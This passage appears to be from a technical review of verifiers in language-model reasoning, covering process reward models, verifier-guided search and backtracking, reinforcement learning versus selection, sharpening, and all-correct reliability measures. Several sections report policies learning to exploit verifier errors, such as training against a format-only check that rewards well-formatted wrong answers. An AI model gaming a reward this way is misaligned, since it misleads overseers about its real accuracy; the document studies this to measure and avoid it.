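Even the improved verifiers accept many wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, call this overcredit bias and measure it on PRMBench, another test with labelled steps. The table includes the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table's last column is the second divided by the third, which is how many times a pass multiplies the odds that a step is correct.

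| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

The factor is 20 for the hypothetical unit tests described earlier, which pass 5% of wrong programs. A pass from any of these step verifiers is weak evidence that a step is correct. A rejection is more informative, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejects wrong steps nearly seven times as often as correct ones.

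This verifier is less reliable on longer solutions. If its errors were independent, it would accept every step in only 39% of flawless 20-step solutions, and in 28% of 20-step solutions with a single mistake.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of solutions are correct throughout, because a flawed solution usually contains many good steps before its first mistake. A verifier that accepted every step would be right 73% of the time, and the standard training method, which grades each step separately, does little to discourage accepting everything.

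Their alternative, PRISM, trains the verifier on pairs of next steps that follow the same beginning, one correct and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the correct one higher. PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and used them too early, as wrong next steps. In solving a quadratic equation, for example, the final root would count as wrong if it came before the simplifications that lead to it. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels, but it may also teach a verifier to reject legitimate shortcuts.

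After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, but rejected 13% of correct steps, up from about 4%. A pass became stronger evidence that a step was correct, since correct steps were now 1.9 times as likely to pass as wrong ones, while a rejection became weaker evidence that a step was wrong. Final-answer accuracy improved in both best-of-n and guided search.

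Agrawal and colleagues think it is worth rejecting more correct solutions to accept fewer wrong ones, because false positives limit accuracy, as Stroebl and colleagues showed for unit tests, while rejecting correct solutions only slows things down. This holds for best-of-n if no wrong solution ever passes. It is a much less safe assumption in a search, where rejecting a correct step can remove the only path to the answer.

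### Steering a search

A process verifier can intervene before a solution is finished. In a typical guided search, the policy writes several possible next steps, the verifier scores each partial solution, and the search keeps the best few and extends them. The search can then spend computation on promising attempts, whereas plain sampling would also finish the ones that are likely to fail.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using two seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to generate the solutions. Some verifiers scored individual steps, and others, called value models, predicted from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. Guided search found more right answers when the number of samples was small. Its lead shrank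 as the number grew, and plain sampling eventually overtook it.

The cause was pruning. The verifiers sometimes ranked all of the policy's valid partial solutions below invalid ones, and the search then discarded every valid one.

A simplified example shows why a bigger budget favours plain sampling. Suppose the policy solves a problem 10% of the time. Suppose a guided search always has a valid path available but has to prune five times, and the verifier keeps a valid path 90% of the time at each pruning. The search then succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time.

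| Solutions | Plain sampling | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 8 | 57% | 59% |
| 16 | 81% | 59% |
| 32 | 97% | 59% |

Real searches improve somewhat with more samples because they keep more paths. But if the verifier consistently underrates the valid approach to a problem, the extra paths will mostly be more versions of the approach it rates higher. Plain samples avoid this problem because no verifier scores them until they are finished.

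Yu and colleagues measured coverage, not the accuracy of the selected answer. By that second measure, guided search might keep its lead up to larger budgets, because on hard problems plain sampling produces mostly wrong solutions to choose from. The policy models were also small by current standards and the step labels were noisy, so plain sampling probably overtakes guided search at a different budget in newer systems.

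### How small errors grow

Pruning fails when the verifier makes a serious mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that a search can also fail when all of the verifier's errors are tiny.

They start from an ideal verifier, whose score for a partial solution is the exact probability that the policy will finish it correctly. Completions estimate the same quantity. If the search picks each next step with a probability proportional to

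(policy's probability of the step) × (verifier's score after the step),

the finished solutions have exactly the distribution that rejection sampling with an oracle would give: the policy's own correct answers, in the policy's own proportions.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy writes a string of letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the string is correct if it contains no c. With 50 letters, a random string is correct about once in 640 million tries, while the guided search finds a correct string every time in 50 steps.

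Now suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 5%. No score is more than 5% off, but the search uses the verifier's scores to choose each letter, so the error compounds over 50 letters. A string of 50 a's becomes 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5, times as likely as a string of 50 b's, although the two should be equally likely. With 200 letters the factor would be over 17,000. Both strings are correct here, so the only harm is a distorted mixture. If the verifier similarly overrated the steps of a plausible but wrong method, the search would favour that method.

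In a second example, the verifier is accurate but one step late, so its score reflects every step except the newest. All the options for the next step then get the same score, which makes the score useless for choosing between them. The score reflects whether that choice was good only after the search has taken another step, which suggests letting the search go back.

### Backtracking and what it guarantees

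Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, treats the search as a random walk on the tree of partial solutions. At each move, the walk can add a step or delete the latest one. Adding a given step has a weight equal to the policy's probability of that step times the verifier's score after it. Deleting the latest step has a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current partial solution. The walk picks among these options in proportion to their weights. (For the proof, it also stays where it is half of the time.)

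An inflated score makes the walk more likely to step to a partial solution, but also more likely to back out of it. In the letter example, ignoring moves on which the walk stays put, it backs out of a string ending in "a" 50.6% of the time and one ending in "b" 49.4% of the time. Over many moves the two effects cancel. A finished solution is connected to the tree only through the partial solution one step shorter, and the weight of that connection depends on the policy's probability of the whole solution and on its final score. If the final check is exact, the walk therefore visits finished solutions in the right proportions in the long run, and errors in the partial solutions' scores affect only how long this takes.

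The main theorem makes the time precise. Let H be the number of steps in a solution, and suppose that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true probability. After a number of moves that grows roughly as

H²(1 + ε)⁴,

the finished solutions are as close as desired to the correct distribution. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution, in which case it has to start again, and this raises the total to about H³. A refinement brings it back to about H². For 50 steps, leaving out constants, H² is 2,500 and H³ is 125,000. That is far more than the 50 moves of a search that never turns back, and far less than 640 million attempts of 50 letters each.

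The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. The final check must be exact, which limits the full guarantee to fields where answers can be checked almost perfectly. The bound on the scores is also relative, so it is hard to satisfy for partial solutions that are unlikely to succeed. If the policy would recover from a mistake once in 10,000 completions and the verifier scores that step 0.3, the score is 3,000 times too high. The process verifiers in Agrawal and colleagues' table, which pass a quarter to three-quarters of wrong steps, are probably far less accurate than the theorem requires.

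A second theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average over correct solutions and doesn't need an exact final check, but its guarantee is much weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, a typical correct solution is at most 48H(1 + ε)²/δ times less likely than it should be. For H = 50 steps, errors of ε = 5% and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 26,000. The number of moves grows as H⁵. The theorem rules out exponential failure, but its bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that some more natural assumptions, such as a limit on the absolute size of the errors, are too weak for any efficient method to succeed.

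Their experiments were small. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a simple Python function. Backtracking brought the lengths of the test cases closer to the correct distribution than one-way search did, but made no clear difference to their variety. In another, the model had to write sentences without the letter e, and a judge found the results with backtracking more coherent. The gains generally required extra computation. None of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning, so it is still unknown whether backtracking would help the searches that Yu and colleagues studied.

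### Evidence that would separate reasoning from score

A process verifier can raise accuracy by judging final answers, by contributing its own knowledge, or by finding solutions in which the language model reasoned well. Only the last reveals the language model's reasoning, and final-answer accuracy doesn't distinguish among the three.

The most direct test holds the final answer fixed. For each of several hundred questions, a researcher would collect solutions that all reach the right answer, some through sound reasoning and some not, and have the verifier pick one. Graders who don't know which solution it picked would judge the reasoning. Suppose 80% of the candidates are sound. If 80% of the verifier's picks are also sound, it is checking nothing beyond the answer. If 90% are sound, it is doing more, and 400 questions would be enough to establish the difference.

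Editing solutions would show what a verifier's step scores depend on. Changing only the final number in a sound solution should lower the last step's score and leave the others unchanged. Inserting an error near the start while keeping the right final answer should lower the score of the step that contains the error. Verifiers that have shifted towards scoring the final answer would fail the second test.

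Sound written reasoning still does not prove that the policy reached its answer that way, because it may have remembered the answer and written a justification afterwards. The study of miracle steps, its name for sudden jumps to a correct result, tested for this by making the small model answer without any working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the solutions with such jumps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions. This is consistent with recall, but when the right answer is a small whole number, 64 guesses will often include it by chance. A stronger test would change the numbers in the problem, or alter an intermediate result and let the policy continue. If the policy is using its written steps, its final answer should change accordingly.

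Guided search also needs a control for the verifier's own ability to solve the problems. Picking the best of four finished solutions gives the policy at most 2 bits of information, but picking the best of four continuations at each of ten steps can give it up to 20 bits. Specifying an AIME answer takes just under 10. A verifier that can solve the problem could therefore lead a weak policy to the answer step by step, even though the policy would write every word of the solution. Researchers should report how often the verifier solves the same problems alone, and how often the policy produces the chosen solution's key steps without guidance. If the policy almost never produces them, the search result mostly reflects the verifier's ability.

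## Whether training can move the gain into the model

Selection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so every new question requires generating and checking extra answers again. Developers can instead use the verifier during training to make the model more likely to write the kind of answer the verifier accepts. If this works perfectly, one answer from the trained model is as good as a selected answer from the original.

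Training also lets developers use better verifiers, such as reference answers. These exist only for solved questions, but what the policy learns from them may carry over to new questions. If it does, pass@1 rises on questions for which the user has no verifier, and the policy has improved. But pass@1 may also rise only because training made the policy's existing right answers more frequent, and the verifier's acceptance rate may rise because the policy learned to exploit the verifier's errors.

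### Three ways to train on a verifier's verdicts

Fine-tuning on selected answers is the simplest method. The developer samples many answers to each training question, discards those the verifier rejects, and trains the model to reproduce the rest. Dorner and colleagues note that developers routinely use this kind of rejection sampling to make training data.

Best-of-n distillation trains the policy so that its single answers have the same distribution as the winners of best-of-n. If few answers have tied scores, this multiplies the probability of an answer at score percentile u by about n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 8, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes eight times as likely, and one in the middle a sixteenth as likely. A perfectly distilled model would match best-of-8 quality with a single answer. But picking the best of eight answers from the distilled model with the same verifier would be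 equivalent to picking the best of 64 from the original. If the verifier's top scores are misleading, accuracy could therefore start to fall after far fewer samples than before.

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and the verifier's score serves as the reward. A common version, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to one question and gives each answer an advantage:

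advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the accepted ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

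All three methods need the model to produce some right answers already. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Before this training, the model was right 0.08% of the time with a prompt that only described the task and the answer format, so about 99.4% of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then contained both right and wrong answers.

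### From rejection sampling to reinforcement learning

Developers often add a penalty to the reward to keep the trained policy close to the original. The training then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the original policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward is 1 for an answer the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The best possible policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

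(original probability) × exp(reward/β).

Training thus multiplies the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one by exp(1/β) and leaves the proportions among the accepted answers unchanged. As β approaches zero, the probability of a rejected answer also approaches zero, and the trained policy approaches the original policy restricted to accepted answers, which is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. Dorner and colleagues proved this limit and offer it as an explanation for a finding by Xiong and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted answers is competitive with reinforcement learning.

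Training also carries the verifier's errors into the model. For example, a policy might get a programming question right 5% of the time, with tests that pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Answers that pass the tests | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 48% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 51% |

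The 51% is the ceiling that Bayes' rule gives for rejection sampling with these tests. The trained policy reaches it with a single answer, but resampling against the same tests can no longer help, because every answer passes. Dorner and colleagues suggest that the slope of the verifier's ROC curve at the origin may therefore limit reinforcement learning as it limits selection.

This result describes an ideal policy for one question. With no penalty, all mixtures of accepted answers are equally good, so the policy could always give the same accepted answer, right or wrong. The ideal policy can also give every answer its own probability, but a real model uses the same weights for all questions, so it learns patterns across answers and has difficulty learning an error that follows no pattern.

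### Learning from verdicts or from examples

Developers can also skip the verifier and train a model to imitate worked solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared the two approaches mathematically. One method imitates n expert solutions, while the other learns only from n of the model's own solutions, each with a reward. The trained model may write up to H tokens per question. It earns one point for every token of that budget from the moment it reaches the right answer, so earlier solutions score higher.

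The theorem has two conditions:

- The original model's solutions to a question vary widely in how soon they reach the answer.
- The model has a reasonable chance of writing a solution that scores well above its own average.

Under these conditions, imitation can fall short of the best nearby policy by an amount that scales as H/√n, while a method that uses rewards falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the two methods grows as √H. The variety makes imitation worse because it has to copy many ways of reaching an answer, including slow ones, while a method that uses rewards can learn which ways score best. However, the maximum reward is proportional to H, so the gap shrinks relative to that maximum, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a growing difference in accuracy.

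Setlur and colleagues tested reinforcement learning itself only on an artificial task, in which a small model had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Reinforcement learning scaled better than imitation with both the token budget and the amount of data. It began to fall behind the expert at the largest budgets, probably because the learned verifier became less accurate and the policy exploited the verifier's errors. Imitation did better when the original model's solutions varied little.

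The experiments on MATH used Llama models with three and eight billion parameters and compared imitation with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning at large budgets took too much computation. Best-of-n needed about an eighth of the computation at answer time to match imitation's accuracy. These results support using a verifier, but they don't show that training can capture the whole benefit of selection.

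Setlur and colleagues also count fine-tuning on selected answers as imitation, because the training step treats every accepted answer alike. Xiong and colleagues' result suggests that treating them alike matters less when only correctness counts. In Setlur and colleagues' setting, a slow correct solution is worse than a fast one, and a simple accept-or-reject filter discards that difference.

### The evidence for sharpening

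In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning at many sample counts. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models caught up as k grew and had higher coverage once k reached the hundreds. Yang (2026) reports in *What Outcome RL Buys* that, in Yue and colleagues' tests with up to 1,024 samples, only 0–1% of problems in AIME 2024 and MATH-500 were solved by a trained model but not by the original. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had added no reasoning that the original models couldn't already produce. Other researchers use the term "sharpening" for improvement without new reasoning.

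A simplified example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model solves each question 5% of the time. Training raises this rate to 60% on four-fifths of the questions but lowers it to 0.01% on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 48%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to about 80%.

The ideal policy in Dorner and colleagues' theorem would not lose coverage in this way, because it keeps every correct answer that the verifier accepts. Real training can lose coverage on hard questions. If the policy solves a question once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight answers contains a correct one 0.8% of the time, so training rarely reinforces it. Updates from easier questions may make that correct answer even rarer.

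Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that training had apparently taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve, since it got them wrong before training and right afterwards. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before this training.

| Samples from the untrained model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
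| Coverage of the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model solved all 29, as the sharpening view predicts, but this was an easy test. The researchers had counted a problem as wrong before training if the model missed it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Ordinary samples were already right almost a quarter of the time. The result therefore gives little evidence about problems that the untrained model solves once in 10,000 tries.

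Sharpening can also mean, more literally, making a model's likely answers still more likely, but this fits the evidence less well. Power sampling does this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a fixed power and rescaling. It uses no verifier, so it favours a common wrong answer over a rare right one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME problems, power sampling was no better than greedy decoding. If training only sharpens, it must do so selectively, using information from the verifier about which answers to favour.

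Zhang and colleagues also had the untrained model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and substituting about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of that gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. With 256 samples, the untrained model with substitutions covered 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So the accuracy gain did not require all of the trained model's loss of variety, although substitution means running both models at every step.

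### Finishing, reliability and format

Pass@1 can rise without changing which problems a model can solve. A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it answers, and training can teach it to finish sooner. Yang separated this effect from others in 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the reasoning model its developers started from.

Accuracy is the share of answers that finish times the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers before training and gets 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right, for 64.8%. Setting aside newly solved problems, Yang would attribute 21.6 points of the gain (0.30 × 0.72) to finishing and 1.2 points (0.60 × 0.02) to reliability. A third part, reach, is the gain on problems where the original model finished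 all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the corresponding losses.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers. Raising the limit often had the same effect as training. On the problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%, but the original models reached 80% when Yang gave them 64,000 tokens.

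Sixteen of the 20 models were trained with limits high enough for the original model to finish at least 93% of its physics answers. At those limits, reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing contributed 0.2 points. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, by resampling the original model, reading solutions, or both, and confirmed only five.

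These figures probably understate what training added. Yang's definition excludes problems that the original model never got right but on which it left some attempts unfinished. Those problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. But some of the reliability gain came from answer formats. In a sample of 40 problems that the trained model got right more often than the original, there were 12 where the two models' solutions differed only in the form of the answer or how the grader treated it.

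When training is short, the gain can come mostly from better formatting. Du and colleagues scored another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in two ways: a strict score that required the right answer in a particular wrapper, and a lenient score that required only the right answer. Short training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. Adding a few directions to the model's internal activity, without training, had almost the same effect, raising the strict score from 5.0% to 19.2%. But another 2,000 training steps raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the model's mathematics.

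### Cases in which coverage rose

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that sharpening depends on what happens before reinforcement learning. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved versions of it during training. Reinforcement learning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In that order, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32. When they skipped supervised fine-tuning, both rose. For a version trained on only four billion tokens, pass@1 went from about 2% to 18%.

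Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during imitation training, so there was little left to discover through reinforcement learning. The results were weaker on the harder MATH problems until the team added more mathematics to the pretraining data. Training also failed for some random seeds on the earliest versions, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

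A rise in pass@32 is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, who found the reversal only at much larger k. If training raises the success rate on a question from 1% to 10%, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%, even though the original model could already solve it. Without results for hundreds or thousands of samples, we can't tell whether the model learned new solutions or only finds its rare ones more often.

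The sharpening view fits less well for tasks that take several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. The table shows how many questions of each kind the agents solved at least once in 64 attempts.

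| Questions (100 of each) | Untrained | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the two agents were about equal with few attempts, and the trained one pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. But the trained agent gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, for which the figure is about 4%. Some of the gained questions were probably within the untrained agent's reach, because an agent that solves a question in 1% of attempts fails all 64 attempts more than half the time.

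The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is clearer. Another copy of the model, trained to imitate expert demonstrations on the same 200 training questions, solved only 73 of the questions with dependent searches. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved.

### Guessing at large sample counts

Much of the dispute relies on coverage measured on problems with short answers, which a model can guess. Random guessing would find the right answer to an AIME problem 23% of the time in 256 tries and 64% of the time in 1,024.

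Guessing can make training look harmful. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, and its guesses scatter over many numbers and hit the right one 0.5% of the time. After training, it still can't solve the problem, but it nearly always gives the same wrong number and hits the right one only 0.05% of the time. Pass@256 falls from 72% to 12%, even though the model hasn't lost any ability to solve the problem. Training makes answers less varied, so this effect could explain part of any crossing between coverage curves when researchers check only final answers.

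The study of miracle steps found that coverage can be far higher when only final answers are graded than when the solutions must also be sound. Zhang and colleagues graded only final answers, so their comparison of 67.5% with 61.4% at 256 samples has the same weakness.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as programs with thorough tests or formal proofs. For tasks with short answers, they can have people read the solutions that account for the difference at large k. A low success rate is also a warning sign. A right answer that appears once in 1,000 samples of an AIME problem is no better than random guessing, but one that appears in a quarter of them almost certainly isn't luck.

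### One faulty verifier used in two ways

Hou compared selection and training by giving both the same faulty verifiers, which were altered versions of a program that grades GSM8K answers correctly. One version reversed 10% of the program's verdicts at random. Another checked only that the response had the required format.

For selection, the untrained model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and the verifier picked one answer per question. For training, the verifier supplied the reward for 80 steps of GRPO, and the exact grader then scored the trained model's single answers to 1,319 test questions. The untrained model's single answers were right 20.9% of the time on the 512 questions and 18.3% of the time on the 1,319 test questions. Hou ran each kind of faulty training twice.

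| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Share of the gain kept | After training | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | about 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

Random errors removed almost half of the gain from selection but had no clear effect on training. The format check made selection useless and removed most of the benefit of training.

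Random errors in the verdicts hurt selection because it returns one answer, and a single mistaken verdict can make that answer wrong. For example, if 5% of the samples for a question are right and 10% of verdicts are reversed at random, the selected answer has at most a 32% chance of being right, by Bayes' rule.

Training combines many of the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier reverses a share ε of them, a right answer gets an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one gets ε. The difference is 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 when ε is 10%. Right answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model moves in the right direction on average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation only partly cancels the reduction from 1 to 0.8, because the random errors also change the standard deviation. Hou argues that the cancellation is exact. For a question with a success rate of 20% and a large group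 of answers, however, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. Adam, the method that turned these signals into changes to the weights, adjusts its step size and may make up some of the rest.

Averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. The format check gives full marks to every well-formatted wrong answer, so more data only makes the model better at producing the format. By the end of training, 97% of responses had the required format, but only about a quarter of the answers were right.

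This also explains why Hou's result is compatible with Dorner and colleagues' theorem. The theorem's ideal policy would learn to give exactly those wrong answers whose verdicts the verifier had reversed. Hou's model had little chance to learn them, because it was trained on only 2,560 of the 6,400 available questions (80 steps of 32) and nothing about a wrong answer indicated whether its verdict would be reversed. A longer run that repeated the same questions many times might teach the model some of the wrong answers that were rewarded by accident.

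The two columns show shares of different gains. The full gain for selection is everything that the 32 samples contained, while the full gain for training is only what training with the exact grader achieved in 80 steps. A longer run was still improving for one of its two seeds. Training lost a smaller share of its gain than selection did, but its full gain was also smaller. Selection with the 10% error rate scored 53.1%, higher than any of the trained models in the table, though Hou warns against comparing accuracies across the two sets of questions.

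The experiment was small, with a single run for the exact grader. With 30% of verdicts reversed, selection kept 14% of its gain, while two training runs kept 61% and 83% on a separate set of questions, so random errors do reduce the gain from training when they are common enough. The bigger uncertainty is how closely the artificial errors resemble real ones. Reward models and language-model judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as favouring long or familiar-looking answers. Those mistakes resemble the format check more than random reversals, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

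### Measurements before and after training

Pass@1 scored by the training verifier can rise whether the model improves or learns to exploit the verifier. Hou discovered this by accident when the evaluation software reused the training reward, and the runs with the format check showed accuracy near 100% at every step. Scoring with a second checker that wasn't used in training avoids this problem. The following measurements on new questions would distinguish the possible outcomes.

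| Measurement | New solutions | Sharpening | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by the training verifier | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Pass@1 by an independent checker | Rises | Rises | Lags behind acceptance, and may fall |
| Coverage by sound solutions at large k | Rises | Stays level or falls | Usually stays level or falls |
| Original model's success on newly solved questions | Close to zero even with many samples | Low but clearly above zero | Few questions are really solved |

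A single training run can produce all three outcomes on different questions, so researchers should report counts for each question as well as averages. They should also count losses. In Yang's data at a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the trained model solved a physics problem that the original failed in all eight attempts in 128 cases, and the reverse happened in 153. Reporting only the 128 cases would give the impression that training had greatly extended what the models could do.

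Both the original and the trained model need to be sampled again on the questions where their results seem to differ, because selecting those questions also selects for lucky and unlucky draws. When Yang drew 56 more samples from four of the original models, they solved 87 of 121 problems that had seemed solvable only after training.

The conditions have to match as well. Both models should have enough tokens to finish their answers, and the report should state how often they finish. The original model should get the prompt that suits it best, since three worked examples alone raised the accuracy of Hou's model from 0.08% to 18.3%. Both models should also use the same decoding method. On Hou's validation questions, the untrained model scored 42.3% with greedy decoding and 21.4% with ordinary sampling, so comparing its sampled score with a trained model's greedy score would add about 21 points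 to the apparent gain.

A researcher would also measure the original model's selected accuracy on the same questions to find out how much of the gain from selection has moved into the weights. Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time with one answer and 60% with best-of-32, and the trained model is right 45% of the time with one answer. Training has produced 25 of the 40 points that selection added to the original model. If best-of-32 on the trained model reaches 75%, the verifier can still add to what the model has learned. If best-of-32 accuracy stays at 45% while an oracle would reach 75%, the verifier can no longer identify the right answers that remain, and more training against it is unlikely to help.

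## What the discarded answers show about reliability and rare failures

If a system generates eight answers and returns a correct one, the user can't tell whether the other seven were also correct, or whether one of them was harmful. Researchers need all eight to measure how consistent the model is, what kinds of mistakes it makes, how often it produces something harmful or dishonest, and how much compute each success takes.

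### At least one correct, or all correct

The opposite of coverage is a measure that counts a question as solved only if all k answers are correct. If the answers are independent and each is correct with probability p, this happens with probability pᵏ.

| Chance that one answer is correct | At least one of eight correct | All eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
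| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the all-correct measure, called pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow the rules of a shop or an airline. It succeeds if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times out of eight was about 25%.

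If all the retail tasks had been equally hard, the chance of getting all eight attempts right would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. Such differences raise the all-correct rate but lower coverage.

The estimator for pass^k mirrors the one for pass@k. If c of n runs succeed on a task, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and these estimates are averaged over tasks. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power instead gives 0.8⁵, or 33%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

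Wrongly rejected answers matter much more here than for coverage, because a single one makes a question fail the all-correct test. If a grader rejects 2% of correct answers at random, a model that always answers correctly scores only 85% at k = 8.

*E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks in realistic product settings and gives no partial credit. Over three runs per task, the model Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8%, solving 87.6% of tasks at least once and 58.8% every time. It failed all three runs on about 12% of tasks and had mixed results on about 29%. Selection among these runs could help only on the tasks with mixed results, where about half of the runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 solved 83.0% of tasks at least once and 57.6% every time, so Kimi-K3's lead was mostly on tasks that it solved only some of the time.

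Repeating identical runs can still miss some failures, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also changes the conditions of a task and introduces faults in the agent's tools.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that applies the all-correct measure to questions most people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

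DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. The main score, family pass^4, requires correct answers to all four prompts in a family on four attempts each, so a family fails if any of the sixteen answers is wrong.

The top five of the 18 models gave correct answers 96–98% of the time and solved every family at least once, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families on the all-correct measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on the all-correct measure. On that measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

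The stricter measure also separates the models better. The top five are within about two points of each other on single answers but 12 points apart on the all-correct measure. The contrast was larger on APIFlow-Bench, an agent test described in *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), where scores spanned 44 points when all five runs had to succeed and 7 when one success was enough.

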